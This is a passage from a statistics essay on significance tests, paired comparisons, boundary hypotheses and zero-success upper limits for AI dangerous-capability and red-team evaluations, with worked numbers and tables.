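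Both Astra models have an observed success rate of 100%, so T is zero and the counts contain no evidence of a difference between them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Leaving out the twelfth run is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. Counting it as a failure would raise T only to 1.43, with a Fisher p-value of 1.

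### Is Fisher's test too conservative?

With 20 runs per model, the size of Fisher's test never exceeds 2.5%, and it is far smaller at low success rates. Critics regard this as wasted power. In *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, Fay and Hunsberger (2019) call a test valid if its size is at most the nominal level at every success rate, and note that "exact" usually means valid in this sense. An exact test at the 5% level can therefore have a size below 5%.

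Fisher's test could reach its nominal level if the evaluator rejected the null hypothesis with a certain probability for results near the threshold. Hardly anyone does this, because two researchers with identical data could reach opposite conclusions. In Fay and Hunsberger's example of 1 success in 6 against 7 in 9, the randomised one-sided test at the 2.5% level rejects 70.3% of the time, so two researchers would disagree with probability 41.7%.

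George Barnard proposed a different remedy in 1945, an unconditional test. It considers every possible pair of counts, whereas Fisher's conditional test considers only datasets with the observed total number of successes. For each possible success rate θ shared by the two models, Barnard's test calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and it takes the largest of these probabilities as the p-value. If one model succeeds in all three of its runs and the other fails in all three, the probability of a result this extreme in either direction is 2θ³(1 − θ)³. This is greatest at θ = 0.5, which gives a p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. Fisher's p-value for the same data is 0.10.

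The general recipe does not specify which results count as "more extreme". In Barnard's version, the CSM test, the evaluator starts from the most lopsided result and adds others one at a time, choosing at each step the one that keeps the p-value lowest, subject to conditions of convexity and symmetry. R. D. Boschloo suggested in 1970 ranking the results by their Fisher p-values instead. His test is still valid, and it rejects in every case where Fisher's test does and in some others.

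In *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003) write that Fisher was "bitterly critical" of Barnard's proposal. The dispute is over whether the total number of successes should count as part of the evidence. According to Fay and Hunsberger, Frank Yates later defended conditioning on the total because it gives almost no information about which model is better, so the evaluator should treat it as fixed. Yates also thought that people complained about lost power because they were too attached to the 5% threshold, and that researchers should report p-values instead of declaring results significant or not. Most discussants of his paper, including Barnard, agreed with him. More recent reviews have given more weight to power, and computers are now fast enough that calculation time is no longer an objection to unconditional tests.

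Barnard's original position seems stronger for safety evaluations. An evaluator fixes the number of runs, not the number of successes, and often applies a significance threshold because a developer must decide whether to add safeguards. The relevant quantity is then the false alarm rate of the whole procedure, which under Fisher's test is well below the level the evaluator chose.

An unconditional test can rank outcomes by T. With 20 runs per model, raising the threshold from 3.84 to 4.41 keeps the size just under 5% at every shared success rate. The last column below gives each test's power when A cannot do the task and B succeeds 20% of the time.

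| Test, 20 runs per model | p-value for 0 against 3 | Largest size | Power, 0% against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T with the chi-square threshold | 0.036 | 8.5% | 79% |
| T with the threshold at 4.41 | 0.085 | 5.0% | 59% |
| Boschloo's test | 0.15 | 4.6% | 37% |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.23 | 2.5% | 37% |

The difference between 0 of 20 and 3 of 20 is not significant at the 5% level under any of the three valid tests, so none of them supports the chi-square result. The choice among them does affect power, however. If A never succeeds, Fisher's and Boschloo's tests both need five successes from B to reach significance, while the unconditional test based on T needs four. Boschloo's test has an advantage over Fisher's only when both models sometimes succeed, so it is no better at detecting a capability that the older model lacks entirely.

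Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test for quick calculations and an unconditional test for more power. If a guaranteed limit on the false positive rate is not essential, they suggest the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 0 successes against 3, the mid-p value is 0.12.

They also warn that in small samples an extra run can reduce power. At the one-sided 2.5% level with four runs per model, Fisher's test rejects only if one model succeeds every time and the other never does. If the better model gets a fifth run, the test still rejects only in that case, but the better model must now succeed five times instead of four. For a model with a 90% success rate against one that always fails, the fifth run lowers the power from 66% to 59%. An evaluator can catch this problem by calculating the power of each design the budget allows before running any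 of them.

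## Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators usually give both models the same items, so the results come in pairs. If one model fails an item, the other is likely to fail it too, so the two pass counts are not independent and the formula for separate runs does not apply.

If each model attempts each item once, an item has four possible outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only A passes, or only B passes. Items that only one model passes are discordant. Let b be the number that only A passes and c the number that only B passes.

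A's pass rate is the probability that both pass plus the probability that only A passes, and B's is the probability that both pass plus the probability that only B passes. The two rates are therefore equal exactly when the two kinds of discordant item are equally likely. The full model and the null hypothesis give the same estimates for "both pass" and "both fail", so those terms cancel in the difference between the log-likelihoods. This leaves

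T = 2 × [b ln(2b/(b + c)) + c ln(2c/(b + c))]

This is the same T as for testing whether a coin is fair after b heads and c tails. The concordant items affect the size of the gap in pass rates, but only the discordant items provide evidence about which model is better.

Total scores therefore do not determine T. Suppose A passes 12 of 30 items and B passes 8. If A passes everything that B passes, then b = 4, c = 0 and T = 5.55 (p = 0.019). If they pass no item in common, then b = 12, c = 8 and T = 0.81 (p = 0.37). Treating the scores as separate runs would give T = 1.21 in both cases. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so T could be anything from 23.3 to 72.1, depending on the overlap. Even the lowest value is strong evidence that the two models differ, but closer comparisons need item-level results.

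### McNemar's test and its small-sample versions

Quinn McNemar proposed the usual test for such data in 1947. His statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), has the same large-sample distribution as T, which is chi-square with one degree of freedom.

The exact version takes the number of discordant items as given. Under the null hypothesis, each is equally likely to favour A or B, so b follows a binomial distribution that does not depend on the unknown share of discordant items. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as lopsided in the observed direction. The mid-p value is this p-value minus the probability of the observed split. If b = c, it is instead 1 minus half the probability of the observed split.

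When every discordant item favours the same model, the four p-values are:

| b (c = 0) | T | p from T | p from McNemar's statistic | Mid-p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.55 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 8.32 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

T exceeds 3.84 with three discordant items if all three favor the same model, just as it did with three successes against none in separate runs. The exact test needs six such items to reject at the same 5% level.

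*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports the size of McNemar's test and its variants in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The chi-square version exceeded the nominal 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its largest size was 5.37%. The exact test was very conservative, with an average size of 2.0% overall and 0.9% for 10 to 30 pairs. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%, although its construction doesn't guarantee this. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the chi-square version if slightly exceeding 5% is acceptable, and advise against ever using the exact test.

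They did not evaluate T, citing a finding by C. J. Lloyd that the likelihood ratio and McNemar statistics do not differ in practice. With few discordant items, however, it matters a great deal which of the two an evaluator compares with 3.84. Binomial probabilities give these sizes for nominal 5% tests on 30 shared items:

| Expected discordant items | T | McNemar's statistic | Mid-p | Exact test |
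|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 6.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 2.4% |

The gap between the first two tests comes from splits of 3–0, 6–1, 8–2 and 10–3, where T exceeds 3.84 and McNemar's statistic falls just short. So although the two statistics share a limiting distribution, T is the worse choice for a small paired evaluation. The mid-p test seems a sensible default, because it is easy to calculate and loses less power than the exact test. An evaluator who needs a guaranteed limit on false alarms can use an unconditional test, this time maximising over the share of discordant items. It performed about as well as mid-p in the scenarios of Fagerland and colleagues.

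### Paired tests on large benchmarks

On larger benchmarks, the choice of test rarely matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated pairs of models on 500 items, with success rates between 50% and 90% and varying correlation between the models. It compared five tests: McNemar's chi-square test, the same test with a continuity correction (which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c), the exact test, mid-p, and a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples the items. All five had false positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. For differences that a test should detect 80% of the time according to a large-sample formula, the median power was 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests and 79% for the other three.

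Borderline results can still depend on the choice of significance test. Kotawala compared two open-weight models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Gemma was right and Llama wrong on 295 items, and the reverse was true for 249. The models were both right or both wrong on the other 9,498, so the evidence for a difference comes from about one item in eighteen. McNemar's statistic and T are both 3.89. The p-value is 0.049 by the chi-square and mid-p tests and 0.054 by the exact test, and the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero.

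Nobody should base a decision on which side of 0.05 such a result falls. Kotawala offers a more useful number, the count of shared items that would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size:

N = 7.85 × (variance of the per-item difference)/(difference in pass rates)²

For the 0.46-point gap on HellaSwag, N is 20,255, about twice the size of the benchmark. A safety evaluator can use the same formula to plan an evaluation. If A alone passes 15% of items and B alone passes 5%, the variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 and the difference is 0.10, so N is about 150.

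Pairing usually reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, a formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired formula. Kotawala also warns of a shortcut that roughly halves the correct N. Several common calculators give a per-group sample size for independent data, and a user may multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models' results. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

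All of these calculations assume that the items are independent. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, the gaps between models cluster by subject. When Kotawala accounted for this clustering, the number of neighbouring pairs in the top ten that the benchmark was too small to separate rose from four out of nine to six.

### A difficulty parameter for every item

Evaluators who want to allow for differences in difficulty often turn to logistic regression. A natural choice is to give each item i its own parameter αᵢ, which is high for easy items, and to give model A the same advantage β on every item:

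- log-odds that A passes item i: αᵢ + β
- log-odds that B passes item i: αᵢ

The null hypothesis, β = 0, restricts one parameter. Standard software therefore compares T with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, even though this T is exactly twice what it should be.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a probability. If both models pass an item, the fit improves as αᵢ goes to infinity, and the item's likelihood approaches 1 for any value of β. If both fail, the same happens as αᵢ goes to minus infinity. Concordant items therefore contribute no information about β.

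If only A passes, the item's likelihood is σ(αᵢ + β) × σ(−αᵢ). For a given β, this is largest at αᵢ = −β/2, where both factors equal σ(β/2). If only B passes, the same value of αᵢ is best and both factors equal σ(−β/2). Setting every αᵢ to its best value gives the profile log-likelihood of β:

2 × [b ln σ(β/2) + c ln σ(−β/2)]

The alternative is to condition on the number of models that passed each item. Given that exactly one model passed item i, the probability that it was A is

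e^(αᵢ + β)/(e^(αᵢ + β) + e^αᵢ) = σ(β)

The difficulty parameter cancels, and the conditional log-likelihood is

b ln σ(β) + c ln σ(−β)

The profile log-likelihood at β is therefore twice the conditional one at β/2. This doubles the estimate of A's advantage, from ln(b/c) to 2 ln(b/c). The maximised log-likelihood also doubles under both hypotheses, so T doubles. The conditional T is the same as the one at the start of this section, because b is again binomial with probability 1/2 under the null hypothesis.

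Suppose that, of 18 discordant items, 12 favour A and 6 favour B. The conditional analysis estimates that A's odds of passing an item are twice B's, with T = 2.04 and p = 0.15. The regression with item parameters estimates that they are four times B's, with T = 4.08 and p = 0.043. An evaluator using the 5% level would report a significant difference from the second analysis but not from the first.

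The doubled statistic exceeds 3.84 whenever the correct one exceeds 1.92. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom does that 16.6% of the time, so the nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 16.6% on a large benchmark. Adding items does not reduce this rate, because each new item adds a parameter that must be estimated from that item's two observations alone.

Statisticians call the item parameters incidental parameters. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem in 1948. In their model, every unit has its own mean and all units share one variance. According to *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models* (2024), the maximum likelihood estimate of that variance is too small on average by the variance divided by the number of measurements per unit. With two measurements per unit, the estimate averages half the true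 value, however many units there are. *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models* (2026) credits Gary Chamberlain (1980) with showing that the estimate in logistic regression also fails to converge to the true value if the number of observations per unit stays fixed.

The same doubling affects graded scores. If an evaluator gives every item its own mean and scores each model once per item, with normally distributed errors, T is exactly twice the value from a test on the differences between the two models' scores. Extra runs do help here if they are independent and A's advantage is the same on every item. With r runs per model on each item, T is too large by a factor of about 2r/(2r − 1). Five runs reduce this factor to 1.11 and the test's size to 6.3%.

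Conditioning solves the problem without extra runs. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) explains that Neyman and Scott showed that estimates of the parameters of interest converge to the right values if the analysis conditions on the incidental ones. Standard packages offer this as conditional logistic regression, which can also include other predictors. Ordinary logistic regression is consistent when the number of units is fixed, but the paper adds that conditioning can still be better because imprecise estimates of the units' parameters "leak" into the estimates of interest. Treating difficulty as a random effect also avoids a free parameter for every item, though it introduces a variance that may be zero.

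### Regressions with many predictors

A model with a parameter for each item is an extreme case of a regression with too many coefficients for its data. A milder case can arise when an evaluator has a few hundred attempts and wants to account for task type, programming language, available tools and the interactions between them.

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied the case where the number of coefficients, d, is a fixed fraction of the number of observations, n. They assumed that the predictors are random draws from a normal distribution, every true coefficient is zero, and d/n is below 1/2. Under these assumptions, T for a single coefficient tends to a chi-square variable multiplied by a constant greater than 1 that depends only on d/n.

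When d/n is 0.3, the constant is about 1.5. Sur and colleagues simulated 4,000 observations with 1,200 predictors, and the nominal 5% test rejected 11.1% of true null hypotheses. The error was worse for smaller p-values. Values below 0.0001 occurred about 16 times as often as they should, which matters to anyone looking for the most extreme result among many coefficients.

This failure affects the last step of Wilks' proof. T is still close to a squared estimate multiplied by a curvature, and the estimate is still approximately normal. But the estimate's variance is larger than the classical formula predicts, so the curvature no longer cancels it. A standard remedy, the Bartlett correction, divides T by an approximation to its mean. For normal predictors with no effect, that approximation is about 1 + d/n, or 1.3 in the simulation, which falls short of 1.5. The corrected test rejected 7.0%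 of the time, and dividing by the right constant brought the rate to 5.0%.

The result appears to hold beyond its assumptions. In simulations, the corrected p-values remained accurate when predictors took only the values −1 and 1, and when there were just 200 observations and 60 normal predictors. Neither simulation covers a regression with item parameters, in which each predictor is zero for almost every observation. Such a regression also has almost exactly one coefficient for every two observations. Chardon and colleagues note that at that ratio, with normal predictors and no real effects, finite estimates exist only about half the time in large samples.

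The point at which Wilks' approximation fails depends on how many coefficients the hypothesis restricts. For a test of a single coefficient, Sur and colleagues' result implies that the approximation works if d/n tends to zero. The stricter condition of Chardon and colleagues, that d^(3/2)/n tends to zero, applies to a test of all d coefficients together.

The difference arises because each coefficient adds a small excess to T, and the total for all d coefficients is roughly d²/(2n). This total is harmless only if it is small compared with the standard deviation of the chi-square distribution, √(2d), which requires d^(3/2) to be small compared with n. With 1,000 observations and 100 coefficients, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis roughly 6% of the time when it tests one coefficient and roughly 10% when it tests all of them.

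The results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Predictors | True coefficients | Hypothesis fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sur and colleagues: T is a rescaled chi-square when d/n tends to a constant below 1/2 | Random, normal | All zero | One coefficient, or any fixed number |
| Chardon and colleagues: chi-square only if d^(3/2)/n tends to zero | Random, independent standard normal | All zero | All d |
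| Chardon and colleagues: cut-off of order d + ln(1/δ), for n at least d + ln(1/δ) | Random, independent standard normal | Any | All d |
| Chardon and colleagues: worst-case cut-off of order d ln(en/d) + ln(1/δ), for d from 3 to n | Any | Any | All d |

In the last two rows, δ is the false-rejection rate that the cut-off must guarantee. For normal predictors, the cut-off has the same order as the chi-square one, so the extra logarithm in the worst case comes from the arrangement of the predictors. This comparison covers only orders of magnitude. The constant Chardon and colleagues prove for normal predictors is 4 × 10¹³, which is far too large to use in a test.

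An evaluator could easily produce the worst-case arrangement. Chardon and colleagues build it from powers of a single variable, such as 1, x and x². The logarithm appears when the true success rate is so close to 100% that a model fails only about one item in the whole set. With the same predictors, it disappears if the success rate is 50%, or so high that even one failure is unlikely.

Suppose a model passes 29 of 30 tasks, all of different lengths, and an evaluator fits the log-odds of success as a quadratic function of length. A quadratic can dip below zero at one task and stay above zero at all the others, so the full model fits the data perfectly. If length has no effect, the best-fitting success rate is 29/30, and the data have likelihood (1/30) × (29/30)²⁹, or 0.0125. T is therefore 8.77. With two degrees of freedom, the chi-square p-value is 0.012, and the evaluator would conclude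 that length affects success.

But T would have been 8.77 whichever task the model had failed. Given one failure, the exact p-value is 1, because every possible dataset is equally extreme. If the true failure rate is 1 in 30, exactly one failure occurs 37% of the time, so the nominal 5% test has a size of at least 37%. Adding tasks makes this worse if the expected number of failures stays at one, since T for a single failure grows roughly as 2 ln n.

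With one coefficient, the approximation cannot fail this badly, however the predictors are arranged. Chardon and colleagues prove that the probability of T exceeding t is then at most 2e^(−t/2), for any number of observations and any true value. At the 5% level, this gives a cut-off of 7.38. The bound also covers the paired comparison, because its conditional likelihood has only one parameter, β. If all b discordant items favour the same model, T is 2b ln 2 and the bound equals 2 × (1/2)ᵇ, which is McNemar's exact p-value. The bound is much looser when the discordant items are less one-sided. On the HellaSwag pair it gives 0.29, compared with an exact p-value of 0.054.

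## Testing whether a capability is absent

An evaluator with only one model usually wants to know whether it has a dangerous capability at all. The null hypothesis that the capability is absent can mean three things:

- The success rate is exactly zero.
- The success rate is below a stated threshold, such as 5%.
- The success rate is no higher than the floor rate, which is the rate at which graders would record successes without the capability, because of lucky guesses or grading errors.

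T behaves differently under each meaning, and the same run of failures supports different conclusions.

### A success rate of exactly zero

If a model's success rate is exactly zero, it fails every run. The null hypothesis then gives the data a likelihood of 1, which no other rate can exceed, so T is zero however many runs there are. A single success has zero likelihood under the null hypothesis, so it makes T infinite and refutes the hypothesis. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a chi-square distribution, or a mixture of them, for this test.

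Failures cannot confirm that a capability is absent, since a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail 50 in a row. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study of programs that simulate an environment for a planner, calls a zero in its tables a "censored zero", meaning that the event did not occur in the sample. This is weaker than showing that the event cannot occur.

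The hypothesis that a model's rate of harmful text is zero is usually false. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution that gives every token some chance, so every possible text has a positive probability unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to show that the rate is above zero without waiting for a rare harmful output to appear by chance. The method steers a search towards harmful continuations of a prompt, then multiplies the token probabilities to find how likely the unmodified model was to produce each one. The sum of these likelihoods is a guaranteed lower limit on the harm rate. It doesn't limit how high the rate could be, because the search leaves most possible outputs unexamined.

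A single success proves that a model's success rate is above zero only if the grader never passes a failed run. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, a model that cannot do the task still has a 39.5% chance of at least one "success" in 50 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a reproduced harmful output as evidence by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure yields a false positive. A success that passes a fresh check with a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 100. An unchecked success among 50 runs multiplies them by at most about 2.5, because ε is then 39.5%.

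### Successes above a known floor

When graders make mistakes or models can guess, the evaluator has to ask whether successes are more frequent than the floor rate, b. A multiple-choice question with four options has a floor of 25%. Let q be the probability that the model succeeds through real ability on an item that it would otherwise have failed. Its overall success rate is then

p = b + (1 − b)q

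The capability is absent if q = 0, which is on the boundary of q's range because q cannot be negative. The particle detector example from Algeri and colleagues has the same structure, since a signal can only add to the background events.

Let p̂ be the observed success rate. If p̂ is above b, the best estimate of q is (p̂ − b)/(1 − b), and T takes its usual value. If p̂ is below b, that formula gives a negative number, so the best allowed estimate is q = 0. The full model then fits no better than the null hypothesis, so T = 0. Wilks' proof doesn't apply in this case because it requires the log-likelihood to be flat at its maximum. With no successes in 20 items and a floor of 5%, the slope at p = b is about −21.

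In large samples, p̂ is approximately normal and centred on b when the capability is absent. It falls below b half the time, which makes T zero. The other half of the time, T is approximately the square of a standard normal variable that happens to be positive. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, knowing the sign does not change the distribution of the square, which is still chi-square with one degree of freedom. For any positive cut-off c, therefore,

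P(T > c) = ½ × P(chi-square with one degree of freedom > c)

For a 5% test, the evaluator needs the cut-off that a chi-square variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71 (the square of 1.645). The usual cut-off of 3.84 gives a size of 2.5%.

Chernoff proved this result in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* (1954) for hypotheses about which side of a smooth surface the true value lies on. In his setting, as Brazzale and Mameli explain, the true value is on the boundary between the two hypotheses but inside the parameter's range. Steven Self and Kung-Yee Liang extended the theory in 1987 to values at the edge of that range, such as q = 0. For a single success rate, T is the same in both cases, but two or more parameters at their limits lead to other mixtures.

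### What a short test can detect

Suppose the floor is 5% and the model attempts 20 items. Without the capability, the model passes one item on average, and T is zero whenever it passes no more than one. That happens with probability 0.74 instead of one half, because small counts have a skewed distribution. Even with 300 items, the probability is about 0.57.

T is 0.83 for two passes, 2.81 for three and 5.59 for four. With a threshold of 2.71, the test rejects at three or more passes, so its size (the probability of rejecting when the capability is absent) is 7.5%. With a threshold of 3.84, it rejects at four or more, and its size is 1.6%. No threshold gives a size between these two. The next table shows how the sizes change with the number of items, and how often the test detects a model with a true success rate of 15%, for which q is about 10.5%, at each threshold.

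| Items | Size with 2.71 | Detects a 15% rate | Size with 3.84 | Detects a 15% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 46% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 60% | 1.6% | 35% |
| 30 | 6.1% | 68% | 1.6% | 48% |
| 50 | 3.8% | 78% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 97% | 2.8% | 94% |

The size of the 2.71 test is sometimes above 5% and sometimes below it, because the required number of passes jumps from one whole number to the next. These figures apply when the floor is known. If the evaluator has estimated the floor from a sample of the grader's mistakes, the uncertainty in that estimate changes them.

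The 3.84 threshold keeps false alarms well below 5%, but with 20 items it misses a model with a 15% success rate 65% of the time, compared with 40% for the lower threshold. When the null hypothesis is that a dangerous capability is absent, a statistically conservative test is more likely to miss the capability, so the higher threshold is the less cautious choice for safety.

The better threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. With 20 items, the two thresholds give different results only when the model passes exactly three. This happens with probability 6.0% if the true rate is 5% and 24.3% if it is 15%, a ratio of 4.1. If the evaluator considered both rates equally likely beforehand, raising the alarm after three passes is better unless a false alarm is more than 4.1 times as harmful as a miss. If the evaluator gave the capability only a 10% chance, raising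 the alarm is better only if a miss is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems likely for a capability such as helping with a pathogen, where a false alarm usually just leads to more testing.

### Upper limits after zero successes

Now suppose that there is no floor and a model fails all 50 of its runs. The evaluator cannot show that the rate is zero, but can ask how high it might be. The likelihood method tests every possible rate p and keeps those that T does not reject. With no successes in n runs,

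T = −2n ln(1 − p)

If a model fails all 50 runs, T stays below 3.84 for rates up to 3.8%, so the method gives 3.8% as the upper limit of a nominal 95% interval. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals e^(−T/2). At the limit, where T is 3.84, this probability is 14.7%. A model whose true rate is just above the limit therefore fails all 50 runs about 14.7% of the time, and the resulting interval excludes its true rate.

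More runs do not reduce this error. After 5,000 failures the limit is 0.038%, but a model with a rate just above it still has a 14.7% chance of failing all 5,000 runs. The limit falls as n grows, so the expected number of successes for a model at the limit stays at about 1.9. The expected number also does not grow with n in the comparison of two models with rare successes.

The remedy is to use the binomial distribution directly instead of T. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the success rate at which the probability of zero successes is exactly 5%. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 5.8% for 50 runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval, introduced in 1934, is two-sided and allows an error of 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 7.1% for 50 runs. Nazeri and colleagues use the same formula with a stricter error rate, and point out that the lower limit after zero successes is always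 trivially zero.

These limits and some alternatives, all for 50 failures in 50 runs, are:

| Method | Upper limit | Chance of 50 failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| T with 2.71 | 2.7% | 25.9% |
| T with 3.84 | 3.8% | 14.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, one-sided | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Exact, one-sided | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 7.1% | 2.5% |

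An evaluator who only needs to know how high the rate could be can use the one-sided limit, but should choose it before seeing the data. Reporting a one-sided limit after zero successes and a two-sided interval otherwise can raise the total error above 5%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is based on the normal approximation at each candidate rate, or a Bayesian interval. Both do well here, but a common version of the Bayesian interval, which cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end, excludes a rate of zero even though the model has never succeeded. With a uniform prior, it runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. The prior also matters more than usual. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to carry no information can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 50 failures, the estimated chance that the next run succeeds is 1.9% with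 a uniform prior and 1.0% with the equally standard Jeffreys prior.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have long faced the same problem with complications that have not yet happened. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave this formula in a 1983 paper, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

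The formula comes from the exact one-sided limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30. At 50 runs it gives 6.0%, while the exact limit is 5.8%. At 12 runs it errs on the pessimistic side, giving 25% when the exact limit is 22%.

Kaur calculates that a model with no harmful responses to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench has an upper confidence limit of 0.57% on its harm rate, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses 59.4% of the time.

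The n in 3/n has to count independent trials. Red-teamers, who probe models for harmful behaviour, often choose each prompt based on the last response. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run one trial, and that an independent repeat has to start again with a different operator or random seed. Using n = 100 would give an upper limit of 3% for what may be a single unsuccessful trial.

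*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's upper limits become more pessimistic when evaluators combine them. Suppose an attack must get past two independent safeguards, and each has stopped all 50 of its test attacks. Multiplying the two exact limits of 5.8% gives 0.34% as a limit on the chance that both fail. If the true chance were higher than that, the probability of both safeguards stopping all their test attacks would be below 0.25%, so the combined limit is far more conservative than its apparent 5% error rate suggests.

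Upper bounds can also mislead when comparing models. A model that fails all 500 runs has an upper bound of 0.6%, and one that fails all 50 runs has a bound ten times as high, although the data give no evidence that the second is more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that analysts should be "candid" rather than "conservative" and carry the whole range of uncertainty into later decisions. That seems right for a cost-benefit calculation. A regulator enforcing a fixed limit has better reason to use the upper bound, since a developer can lower that bound by running more tests.

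### Why failures are weak evidence of absence

When a test fails to reject absence, there is too little evidence to conclude that the model has the capability. The result is stronger evidence of absence the less often a capable model would produce it. If a capable model would succeed in 10% of runs, 50 failures in 50 runs multiply the odds that the tested model is capable by 0.005. If a capable model would succeed in 0.1% of runs, the same failures multiply the odds by only 0.95.

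Kaur writes that a clean result barely changes the odds that a model is capable, whatever the number of trials, n. This is true only when a capable model would succeed much less often than once in n trials. The claim is fair for the rarest harms, but it understates the value of testing for a skill that a capable model would use reliably.

The comparison also depends on the acceptable harm rate. When Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of 0.05%, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds that the higher rate is the true one by 0.77. If the acceptable rate is zero, the factor is 0.59. Kaur would need 1,386 clean prompts to halve the odds in the first comparison, but only 138 if both rates were ten times higher.

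All these calculations concern the success rate under the conditions of the test. A model may fail because the evaluator gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game on which no frontier model had solved any level beyond the first under the official test software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with different software that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. A thousand more failures under the original software would have lowered the upper limit on the success rate for later levels to 0.3%, but that limit would not have applied to the different software.

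The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on AISI's Zero Energy range, but Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Twelve failures would put an upper limit of 22% on its success rate with the budget it had, but would not limit its success rate with a larger budget.

### Making the developer show that the rate is low

Several proposals for AI regulation would put the burden of proof on developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours making developers prove safety before release rather than leaving regulators to find failures afterwards. Developers would do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition under which the developer must demonstrate that the product stays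 within a regulator's maximum risk thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it falls short of dangerous capability thresholds.

For a success rate, this means reversing the null hypothesis to "the rate is at least the threshold", which the developer has to reject by showing few enough successes. A valid 5% test must clear a model whose rate is exactly at the threshold at most 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the number of runs this requires:

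| Threshold | Runs needed with no successes | Runs needed with at most one success |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The designs in the middle column require the fewest runs, but they often fail safe models. If a model's true rate is one fifth of the threshold, it passes the no-success design only about 55% of the time. Allowing one success raises this to about 76% but requires roughly 60% more runs. The evaluator has to choose the design beforehand, because a developer who fails the 59-run test with one success and then adds 34 runs gets two chances to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

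Chernoff's mixture gives a dangerously low cut-off when there are only a few runs. The hypothesis concerns one side of a threshold, so the mixture's cut-off of 2.71 applies in large samples. If the threshold is a 25% success rate and a model fails all five runs, T = 2.88, and an evaluator using that cut-off would clear the model. But a model that succeeds 25% of the time fails five runs in a row 23.7% of the time, nearly five times the intended 5%. Even a cut-off of 3.84 requires only seven straight failures, which such a model produces 13.3% of the time.

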